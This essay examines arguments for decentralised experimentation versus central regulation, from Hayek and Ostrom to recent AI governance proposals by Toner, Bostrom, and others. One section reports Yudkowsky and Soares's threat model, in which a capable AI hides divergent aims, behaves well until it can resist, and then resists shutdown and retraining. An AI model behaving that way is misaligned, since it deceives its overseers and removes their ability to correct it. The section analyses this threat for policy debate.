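# Decentralised experimentation and spontaneous adjustment in the governance of transformative technology

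## What decentralised experimentation means and why it is defended

In decentralised experimentation, many independent actors (firms, states, laboratories, cities) try different approaches to a problem at the same time, each on its own authority. Spontaneous adjustment occurs when those actors change course because of what they see others do and suffer, without an order from a common superior. The usual alternative is centralised regulation, in which one authority sets rules or grants permission for everyone in its territory. Economists, judges and political theorists developed the case for decentralised experimentation during the twentieth century, mostly with markets, science and local government in mind. The case has since returned in debates about new technology, including advanced AI, where the policy researcher Helen Toner took it up in 2025, drawing on the writer Virginia Postrel.

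In the first spring that a town allows cafés to put tables on the pavement, one owner buys gas heaters, another buys an awning, and a third stays open until midnight. A heater scorches the awning next door, and within a week the other owners have moved their heaters. The midnight opening fills every seat, and half the street copies it. Nobody instructs the owners to make these changes, whereas under centralised regulation the town council would decide about heaters, awnings and hours beforehand, and every café would comply.

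In the example, the cafés develop the product and the council makes rules about it. People who argue about decentralisation often confuse these two levels, but an argument for decentralised development does not by itself support decentralised rule-making. Many cafés can experiment under a single council's rules, and thirty councils can each write different rules, some so strict that no café in the district puts out a table. A country can likewise have a dozen competing developers of a technology and one national regulator, or fifty state regulators and one developer.

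### Dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a single board could plan a whole economy. In his account, everybody plans, and the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the entire system or many people should each plan their own part of it. He called the second arrangement competition. He thought the better arrangement was whichever made fuller use of what people already know, so the choice depends on what kind of knowledge matters.

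Hayek argued that central planners lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows that a tramp steamer is about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. A planning board cannot collect such facts as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The facts also go out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only when something changes, and that deciding promptly means leaving the decision to the "man on the spot".

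A person on the spot knows little beyond it and needs some way to fit their decisions with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system, and his example of tin shows an unusually pure case of spontaneous adjustment. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, the price rises. Users of tin economise, makers of substitutes expand production, and users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them ever learn which of the two events raised the price.

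Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. Judging whether a café's customers want to sit outside at midnight takes knowledge of time and place, but one testing laboratory can settle for everybody whether a heater's valve leaks in cold weather. The concession matters for technology because many questions about dangerous technologies look more like the one about the valve. Prices also reflect only the costs that somebody pays. If a smelter's fumes make the neighbours ill and the smelter owes them nothing, the harm is an externality (a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision), and the price of tin does not reflect it.

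Hayek's earlier essay concerns knowledge that somebody already has. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, he argued that competition also turns up facts that nobody would otherwise have found. It would be absurd to hold a race or award a poetry prize if the organisers knew the winner beforehand, and Hayek inferred that competition is worth having only where its results are unpredictable. Competition must also disappoint people, since plans come into line with one another because some of them fail, a process he compared to negative feedback in engineering. He admitted that the cost is "considerable", but argued that competition should be compared with methods people can use, such as letting only authorised producers make a good, rather than with an ideal in which a computer holds everything that anyone knows.

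Hayek argued that habits change when the few who are willing to try something new succeed, and so force the rest to imitate them. He concluded that if a majority can stop the few from trying, nobody learns what they would have discovered. He called the pressure to imitate a "kind of impersonal coercion", and thought it one of the main reasons people dislike competition.

Hayek's lecture establishes less about technology than its admirers tend to assume. He expressly left aside competition's role in technical progress. He also held that the merits of competition cannot be verified in the cases where it is of interest, because no one can tell how much competition missed without knowing in advance what there was to find. That leaves only comparisons between whole societies, where he thought the historical record supported him. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized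 AI*, an essay that applies Hayek and Polanyi to AI, claims that decentralised systems "consistently outperform" centralised ones, which is more than Hayek could demonstrate by his own method. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, divides the liberal case into two claims, that competition makes the best use of dispersed knowledge and that it creates new knowledge through innovation. The tin example supports only the first. Hayek's difficulty also applies to judging whether a central authority would have done better in a single episode, since there is no record of the discoveries that the other arrangement would have produced.

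### Correcting errors

Even if knowledge were no obstacle, people would still make mistakes. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi asked how a large group can build on its members' successes, and abandon their failures, when nobody oversees the whole. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) proposed testing whether people are co-ordinated at all by isolating them from one another and seeing whether their total output falls. Isolation would not reduce the output of a group shelling peas, but it would reduce that of scientists, because they would soon exhaust the problems they started with.

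Polanyi's model is a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team must finish as fast as possible. If the organiser divides the pieces among the helpers and has them work apart, few of any helper's pieces will fit together. Giving everyone a full duplicate set does little better, because the team is then hardly faster than its best member. The helpers do best when they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can see what has become possible next. If a supervisor directed every move, the team could go no faster than that one person could think. Polanyi called the arrangement co-ordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives. Scientists co-ordinate this way by adjusting to each other's published results, and he regarded the market as a special case in which traders adjust to prices.

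Polanyi offered an episode from his own career as evidence. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to help secure a "balanced development" of science by listing neglected subjects. Panels of eminent scientists, including a reluctant Polanyi, drew up the lists. A year later the Society sent the universities a circular recommending seven new schools of research, which seems to have had almost no effect. The chemists had recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry, ever mentioned the recommendation to him. He took the affair as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. It is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because the committee could only advise. Polanyi also dismissed research in industrial and government laboratories in a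 single sentence. That category includes the wartime project that produced the atomic bomb, which he cited elsewhere in the essay as an application nobody foresaw.

Scientists in Polanyi's account are subject to authority, which readers who cite him in support of leaving people alone tend to overlook. Referees reject papers that look unsound. Physicists ignored a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, without finding a fault in them, because the results seemed too implausible to be worth repeating. Scientists exercise this authority over each other. Each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlaps spread common standards across science, from astronomy to medicine. The standards sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, a risk Polanyi thought worth running. He also conceded that a society organised this way looks "adrift, irresponsible, selfish, apparently chaotic"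 to its critics, and that they are partly right. But without publication and rough agreement about what counts as a result, scientists would be working in isolation, unable to adjust to each other's findings.

The political scientist Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, applied a similar idea to government. He imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could rank every relevant value (full employment, business profit, the protection of small savings), list every possible policy from strict central control to no controls, and work out which yields the most value overall. Or he could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, and compare a few policies. Lindblom called these the root method and the branch method, and he argued that the root method is workable only for very simple problems. Under the branch method, officials choose among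 policies that differ slightly from the present one, see what happens, and repeat the process indefinitely.

An official who attends to so few values will overlook some that matter. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's reply that nearly every important interest has a watchdog somewhere in the system, so agencies and pressure groups correct one another's omissions by "partisan mutual adjustment". This reply makes his argument one about decentralisation, since a single agency could muddle through on its own. But the correction depends on how good the watchdogs are, and people who do not yet know that a policy is harming them have none. According to *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson, 2011), Lindblom never gave up the incremental method but increasingly deplored the quality of inquiry behind public and private decisions.

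Justice Louis Brandeis had already applied the idea of trial and error to constitutional law in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). He counted it among the advantages of a federal system that one brave state, with its citizens' consent, could be a "laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". American lawyers have quoted the sentence ever since in favour of leaving matters to the states, but the state experiment in this case was a law that restricted private ones. Under an Oklahoma act of 1925, nobody could make or sell ice without a licence, and a state commission could refuse one wherever existing plants met the need. A licensed company sued to keep Liebmann, who had no licence, out of the Oklahoma City ice trade. The majority held the restriction unconstitutional and said that calling it an experiment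 did not make it valid. Brandeis would have upheld it, though he acknowledged that it was designed to foster monopoly.

Brandeis was far from sure that such controls would work. Discussing plans to extend them to industry at large, he wrote that merely acquiring the necessary knowledge would be "a formidable task", which is close to what Hayek argued thirteen years later. This uncertainty was his reason for letting a state try. His claim about risk was plausible for ice, because if the act raised prices, only Oklahomans paid them. It would be less plausible for a law whose effects cross state borders. The laboratory image also leaves out free-riding, the temptation to let another state bear the burden of an experiment and then copy the result.

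### Dispersing power

One argument for having many centres of authority would hold even if a central authority knew everything and corrected its mistakes quickly, because it concerns what such an authority can do to people who disagree with it. Its best-known source is Vincent and Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, an arrangement in which several centres of authority have overlapping jurisdictions and none commands all the others. Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, used the term in 1961 for American metropolitan areas, where reformers saw only a muddle of overlapping local governments. Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had managed shared irrigation water, fisheries, pastures and forests for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state.

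Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from the institutions for managing shared resources that lasted. One is that the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. Another is that outside governments respect their right to organise. For larger systems she added nested institutions. Farmers on one canal settle their turns among themselves, a federation settles obligations between canals, and a higher body deals with the river. The upper layers handle whatever crosses the boundaries of the lower ones, so polycentric governance is much more structured than letting everyone do as they like.

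Decentralisation protects against power because no single authority controls all the others. An official who makes a mistake cannot stop a neighbouring jurisdiction from proving him wrong, and a faction that captures one authority does not control the rest. The protection is partial. In later work, Elinor Ostrom listed local tyranny among the weaknesses of self-governing systems, along with stagnation, poor access to scientific information, and trouble with resources too large for small units to manage.

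Suppose that any authority writing rules for a new hazard has a one-in-five chance of getting them disastrously wrong. With one authority, the chance that everybody lives under disastrous rules is 20 per cent. With five authorities that choose independently, the chance that all five go wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, while the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Five authorities are therefore much safer than one if the harm stays within each jurisdiction, since those that go wrong can copy the others, but if a disaster anywhere harms everyone, having five raises the danger from 20 per cent to 67 per cent. If all five enact the same model statute, their choices are no longer independent and the risk is the same as with one authority.

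### Trial without error, and the timing of control

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the case for trial and error to dangerous technology. He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they can show that it will do no harm. Often the only way to find out whether something is harmful is to try it, so a strict version of the rule would forbid anything new. A looser version would still make it harder to introduce new things, which keeps existing dangers in place. For example, a new drug may injure some patients, but the disease it treats is already injuring patients, and a regulator who counts only the new injuries will make people less safe. Wildavsky thought that benefit and harm usually come from the same thing, so screening out the harm also loses the benefit.

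Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting particular dangers and preventing them, from resilience, which means building up general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, that people can use to recover from dangers nobody predicted. He favoured resilience for most cases, but accepted anticipation where people can confidently foresee the danger and know what to do about it. Irrecoverable failures are the hard case for him, because resilience cannot help people who have no chance to correct the error and try again. His defenders can answer that calling a failure irrecoverable before it has happened is itself a prediction, open to the same doubts as any other. That is fair, but it does not show that the prediction is false, and much of the disagreement about the most dangerous technologies is over how much weight to give such predictions.

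The Collingridge dilemma, described in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can change a technology easily early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members worried most about the dust from untarred roads. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give a similar example from the railways, where authorities feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the pressure vessels that were exploding.

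Defenders of decentralised experimentation often cite Collingridge's dilemma against early regulation, but it also counts against late spontaneous adjustment. A town that has spread out around the car cannot cheaply undo that layout, whether a ministry orders the change or each household decides for itself. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct rather than trying to forecast better. This means watching for errors, preferring options that are cheap to reverse, and avoiding dependence on any one technology. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reach a similar position on AI. They reject the choice between acting now in ignorance and waiting until it is too late, because legislators can revise rules, and they want regulators to plan for revision from the start. They also acknowledge that institutions tend to favour stability, so rules persist after the evidence has changed.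 Their solution therefore depends on rules changing faster than the technology becomes entrenched, and they do not show that this usually happens.

### Four conditions

These arguments differ, but they all make assumptions about failure. Brandeis stated one explicitly when he wrote that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". The others are mostly implicit.

1. Failures are visible. Polanyi's helpers can adjust only because they work in sight of each other. A firm that conceals an accident teaches its rivals nothing, and neither does a harm that takes twenty years to appear.
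2. Failures are confined. The damage stays with those who ran the experiment, or at least within their jurisdiction, so that others remain unharmed and can do something different. The arithmetic of the five authorities reverses when this condition fails.
3. Failures are recoverable. Those harmed survive with the means to correct the error and try again. Lindblom's official, who chooses and then chooses again, takes this for granted.
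4. Failures are costly to those who cause them. Hayek's feedback runs through losses. When the loss falls on bystanders, the person responsible may see the failure perfectly well and have no reason to stop.

Some of these conditions can hold without the others. A factory's pollution of a river can be visible, confined to one valley and reversible within a few years, yet continue indefinitely because the owner neither suffers the damage nor pays for it. The conditions also come in degrees. How far a particular technology meets them is a question of fact, which depends on how soon others learned of a failure, how far the damage spread, whether the people harmed could start again, and who paid.

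Centralised regulation would not necessarily do better when one of the conditions is missing. A central authority cannot learn from hidden failures either, its officials seldom bear the consequences of their mistakes, and an error in its rules affects the whole territory at once. But it may be able to supply the missing condition while leaving the experiments to others. A duty to report accidents makes failures visible, and a liability law makes whoever caused them pay for the damage. Whether an outside body can confine failures or make recovery possible depends much more on the technology.

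## Helen Toner's proposal for AI and the replies to it

In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) disagreed with critics' frequent portrayal of AI safety researchers as enemies of technology or as people who cannot bear any risk. The researchers she knew were mostly early adopters of new technology and liked bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She found a better explanation of what annoyed the critics in Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which sorts political opinions by their attitude to an uncontrolled future instead of by left and right.

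### Dynamism, stasis and the policies Toner criticises

Postrel used "dynamism" to mean an open-ended order in which people try things, compete and respond to feedback, and "stasis" to mean an order that values stability and control. She found stasists on both the left and the right in the 1990s. On trade, for example, people on the right who feared for national sovereignty and people on the left who feared for social justice both opposed free traders. Stasists can support growth, but *Progress and Its Enemies*, an essay that applies Postrel's terms to economics, explains that they want it to follow a known and predictable course, and so prefer to leave decisions to experts. By that definition, someone who wants a single government project to build superhuman AI is a stasist, even though they are asking for enormous change.

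Toner thought that several policies popular among AI safety advocates were stasist, though she did not regard AI safety itself as inherently so. Many advocates had long assumed that the world would be safer with few leading AI projects, ideally one. They reasoned that a handful of projects could coordinate more easily if they came close to human-level AI before anyone had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend), and that a government could oversee them more easily. Toner cited *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper which concluded that reducing the number of development teams improves safety. She also objected to nonproliferation (keeping dangerous systems in few hands), which she had already criticised in an essay on adaptation buffers (the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability).

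Licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training a frontier model, was briefly popular in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that introduced the approach, offered it as one option among several, but for months the people most worried about existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation. In August 2023, Toner helped organise two workshops on how licensing might work, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She also disliked the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory". Most of the answers she had heard ended with a single project building human-level AI and put off the question of what should happen next.

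A single project centralises development, licensing centralises rule-making, and nonproliferation restricts use. Toner's objection to the single project therefore does not automatically extend to licensing. An objection to licensing needs a separate argument about how well one office can judge new technology.

Toner expected AI safety advocates to answer that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead or powerless, and she agreed. Catastrophic misuse of AI, or AI systems that escape human control, could permanently destroy an open-ended order. But she added, if people avert these disasters "by massively concentrating power, we haven’t succeeded". People would still need to find a way of living that leaves room for decentralised experimentation, spontaneous adjustment, creativity and risk-taking. This way of living might resemble today's liberal democracies, with their markets and borders, but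 she thought it more likely to differ from them as much as they differ from feudalism.

Toner also made human agency a core component of dynamism, a condition she found only implicit in Postrel's book. Postrel recounts in *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done* that the columnist Ross Douthat called Elon Musk a dynamist because Musk's main commitments are to exploration and discovery. An economy of AI systems trading with one another could also be full of exploration and discovery, but under Toner's condition it would not count as dynamist if humans had no part in its decisions.

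Toner preferred Postrel's term to "democracy" or "human flourishing" because it is more specific about the drawbacks, namely that decentralisation is messy and taking risks leads to failures. She did not say how large a failure she would accept, or who should bear it. She wrote that she did not really have any solutions, and she gave no example of decentralised institutions that had coped with a danger of the size she feared, so her essay sets a goal without showing that anyone can reach it.

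### Postrel's five rules and Toner's policies

Postrel gave five characteristics of the rules that a dynamist order needs:

1. They let individuals, alone or in groups, act on what they know.
2. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways.
3. They allow people to make commitments that others can believe, understand, rely on over time and enforce.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
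5. They provide a framework inside which people can set up more specific rules that compete with one another.

Toner saw transparency as serving the rules on individual knowledge, commitments and criticism. It fits the rule on criticism best, because if developers publish how they test their models, outsiders can find fault with the tests and rivals can learn from other developers' accidents. It fits the rule on commitments less well, because a company that publishes a safety policy can later rewrite it unless a court or a customer can hold the company to it. Information also does not always enable people to act. A hospital that reads a worrying report about a model can change supplier, but someone attacked by a stranger using that model has no such choice.

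In Toner's view, audits help to create and enforce credible commitments, and could also form one of the nested frameworks in Postrel's last rule. Whether they fit that rule depends on their design. They fit if several auditors use different methods, and insurers and customers choose which of them to trust. If a government makes every developer pass the same audit before releasing anything, the arrangement comes close to the system Postrel criticised, which "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". Supporting audits is therefore too vague a policy to count as either dynamist or stasist.

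Open models have weights (the numbers that training produces) that anyone may download and modify. Toner valued them because they let many people use, test and study AI on their own initiative. They also suit the rule about simple units that people can combine, to which she matched no policy. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so it cannot correct the mistake if the model turns out to be dangerous. Toner allowed for this with a narrow exception, "some precautionary friction" before anyone releases a frontier model openly. Somebody has to decide which models count as frontier models and how much friction is enough. If every developer decides for itself, the least careful one determines how much risk everybody faces, so Toner's exception seems to need a common rule for the most dangerous models.

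### Bostrom's urn

Toner's main example of stasist thinking was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which she called probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

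To show what one might look like, he imagined that nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but students would guess the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would hide theirs. Before long, people would start destroying cities.

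The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom called the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

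- States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where states see their vital security at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

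People who want to disperse power tend to value limits on policing and the lack of a world government. The hypothesis therefore comes close to directly denying that a decentralised order can survive every technology it might produce.

Bostrom described other dangers besides easily made nuclear weapons. A technology could give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, reward billions of people for small actions that together ruin the climate, or cause a disaster by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarked that it was lucky the mistake was in the second calculation rather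 than the first. Both calculations came from secret government programmes, so restricting a technology to a few such programmes does not remove the danger of accident.

Bostrom arrived at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. He argued that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, and that deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. Improving people's motives helps surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many ill-disposed people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. He suggested treating that number as about equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude across a wide range. If the range covers four powers of ten, halving the number of ill-disposed people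 (the "apocalyptic residual") shifts it by log₁₀2, or about 0.3, of those four powers, which lowers the risk by roughly 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom's rough estimate was a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing mass destruction, together with global governance for the dangers that states create. Bostrom illustrated the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene when it detected something suspicious. He estimated that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

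Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately left out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and warned readers not to infer that those arguments are weak. A reader commenting on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, complained that his opponents often overlook how narrow his claim is, namely that mass surveillance is necessary given a biological weapon that could kill billions after a single malicious use. The same reader quoted Bostrom's statement that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, not every danger calls for watching everyone. If only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, a government that feared an accident in training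 would need to inspect only those companies.

### The argument from a single attempt

The easily made weapons in Bostrom's argument are dangerous only if someone wants to use them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be fatal even if everyone involved meant well.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from how developers make AI systems. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and many different internal aims could produce the same performance. While the system is weak, developers can observe it, switch it off and retrain it. A much more capable system could resist, and if its aims differed from theirs, it would have reason to behave well until resistance was likely to succeed. Developers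 therefore find out whether their methods work only when the system is strong enough to win, and if the methods fail, nobody is left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the developers to engineers launching a space probe, who can test it on the ground as much as they like but cannot reach it to repair a fault that appears only in space.

If this is right, trial and error fails for superhuman AI at the one point where it matters. More developers would also mean more danger, since a failure by any of them would kill everyone. But a single official project would have no more chance of correcting a failure, so Yudkowsky and Soares did not ask for one. They wanted an international agreement to stop anybody from building such a system, with monitoring of the computer chips it would require. This calls for a great deal of central authority over development, though not for the cameras that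 Bostrom imagined everyone wearing.

The argument depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems. If capabilities grow gradually and several developers have systems of similar strength, a system might try to escape control and fail, and everybody could learn from the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such lessons will not carry over reliably, because earlier tests leave out the difference between a system that cannot win and one that can. Their critics can point out that engineers often work with partial evidence, and that fixes developed on small systems sometimes hold on larger ones. That is not very reassuring when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, but it means the argument needs evidence about AI as well as logic.

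### Toner's answer to Bostrom

When Toner criticises Bostrom's paper, people ask her what the alternative is. She gave three replies in a footnote. First, if black balls are real, humanity is probably finished anyway. Second, much AI safety thinking fixates on solutions to black balls while ignoring how bad those solutions would be in a world without them. Third, there may be some pure black balls, but there are probably many dark grey ones whose danger depends on wider social conditions, so people should not presume that all of them are black.

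It helps to write the choice as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, *s* the probability that a regime of surveillance would then prevent a devastation that would otherwise happen, *H* the harm of that devastation, and *C* everything the regime costs, including the chance that its rulers abuse it. The regime is worth having only if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

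Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent and *s* is 20 per cent. Then the regime reduces the chance of devastation by 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if its total burden, *C*, is below 2 per cent of the harm of devastation. Toner's pessimism about black balls amounts to a low estimate of *s*. She objects to the solutions because people would bear *C* in every world, including the safe ones. Her point about grey balls lowers *p* and also suggests less burdensome measures.

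None of this refutes Bostrom, who agreed that the case for surveillance weakens as *p* falls. He would dispute the pessimism about *s*, since he argued that many vulnerabilities are survivable if the world prepares in time. Bostrom and Toner also agree more about grey balls than Toner's tone suggests. Bostrom listed partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Toner endorsed differential technological development, Bostrom's 2002 principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Her case would be weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares. If *p* for superhuman AI is close to one, the downsides of control in a safe world hardly matter, and her first reply becomes more a prediction of failure than an objection.

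### When the rules change too fast

Postrel's rules call for lasting commitments and for frameworks that people build inside other frameworks. Both take time to develop, and rapid technological change may not leave enough.

Game theory shows why time matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat. Players who expect to meet again can still cooperate, because anyone who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. If both stop cooperating for good once either has cheated, each does at least as well by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. A technology likely to end or transform the game before the next round can push that chance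 below one half, and then even patient players cheat.

The players may also stop knowing what the payoffs are. They can plan around bad luck if they know the odds, but not if they cannot tell whether they are still playing the same game. Nuclear weapons drastically changed relations between the great powers, but mostly along one dimension, and the powers had decades to adapt. Advanced AI might change war, work, trade and politics at once, and change them again before anyone had adapted. Contracts, treaties and professional norms would then fail even if nobody set out to destroy them.

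This is a problem for Toner because spontaneous adjustment needs something stable to adjust to. A society could still build houses, ports and power stations faster while going slowly on smarter-than-human AI, because faster construction mostly doesn't change the rules by which people deal with one another. Nor does the problem favour central planning, since planners also need predictable conditions. The remedy that fits best is cultural. People would stop admiring disruption for its own sake but still honour those who build useful things, and they would believe that superhuman AI needs collective consent and shouldn't be left to the boldest developers.

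Without enforcement, such a norm relies on restraint from the developers least inclined to show it. If the consent is to be real, some institution has to establish whether people consent and enforce a refusal, which brings back a central authority for this one decision.

### Resilience and domain bodies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected the premise that AI will change everything so abruptly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared it to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. In their account, a new AI method must first become a useful product, and then firms and public bodies must reorganise their work around it. Both steps depend on how quickly human institutions can adapt, however fast laboratories develop new methods. If so, people will have time to see failures and respond to them.

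Narayanan and Kapoor therefore made resilience the aim of policy, much as Wildavsky had. They favoured measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They opposed nonproliferation because it is hard to enforce as the cost of building capable models falls, and because it makes everyone depend on a few suppliers and exposes them all to those suppliers' flaws. They also doubted that developers can prevent misuse through safeguards in the model itself. A model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas the recipient's mail filter can check the sender and the link. Hayek's point about knowledge of particular circumstances thus supports putting defences close to where an attack arrives.

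The argument is strongest for harms that spread with adoption, such as fraud, discrimination and job losses. Slow adoption offers less protection against an AI system that does damage while its developer is still testing it, before any customer has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that engineers have long restrained powerful automated systems by limiting their permissions and building in fail-safes. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such restraints have never had to hold against something more intelligent than the engineers. The two pairs therefore disagree less about regulation than about whether superhuman AI is a coherent idea and could exist soon.

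In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* (2026), Chalmers argued that if knowledge about AI is mostly local, its regulators could be local too. He rejected proposals to let "affected communities" govern AI, because nobody can define the boundaries of such a community and because activists and professionals tend to dominate its meetings. He preferred to rely on existing bodies. Oncologists learn what AI does well and badly in cancer medicine by using it, so he thought their profession should govern its use there. A licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer can charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer can decline to buy. Developers would then have to satisfy many independent bodies, which are harder to capture than a single regulator.

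Chalmers reserved a few questions for states, or for states acting together, including the security of frontier models' weights and thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities. This applies Elinor Ostrom's idea of nested institutions to AI and fits Toner's aims better than any of the policies she listed, but it is incomplete. Chalmers conceded that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. Criminals who use AI don't belong to a professional association that could discipline them. A reader of the essay objected that Ostrom's farmers wanted to use their resource as well as preserve it, while taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars may call them unsafe to keep their jobs.

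### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, proposed that governments should mostly refrain from restricting AI now while preparing to regulate it well later. Both authors work at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. The institute's announcement, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), sets out four assumptions behind the proposal:

- AI could bring a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
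- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such importance for national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until they need it.

The policies that follow are mostly ways of gathering information and expertise. They include reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at laboratories and higher pay for technical staff. Winter and Bullock argued that the burden on companies would be tiny. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

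They also wanted definitions that a regulator can update. They contrasted these with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

The proposal is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argued that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the money many times over. This reasoning works if the worst possible result is wasted money, but not if the measure also has a small chance of doing great harm, because that harm would deserve equally heavy weight.

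Winter and Bullock took this seriously when it came to state power. They left wider emergency powers off their list, and pointed to a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the AI company Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They noted that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, and admitted they had no solution.

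In his newsletter, the AI company founder Jack Clark presented the idea as "a third way" between regulating and not regulating (Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*). In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) expected people who are confident that strict regulation is worth its drawbacks to find the proposal too weak, though better than the status quo. Bullock also expected libertarians to object that a government with a new tool will look for reasons to use it, and could not promise otherwise. One reader replied that the plan assumes expert agencies with some political independence, which a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission had made harder to maintain in the United States.

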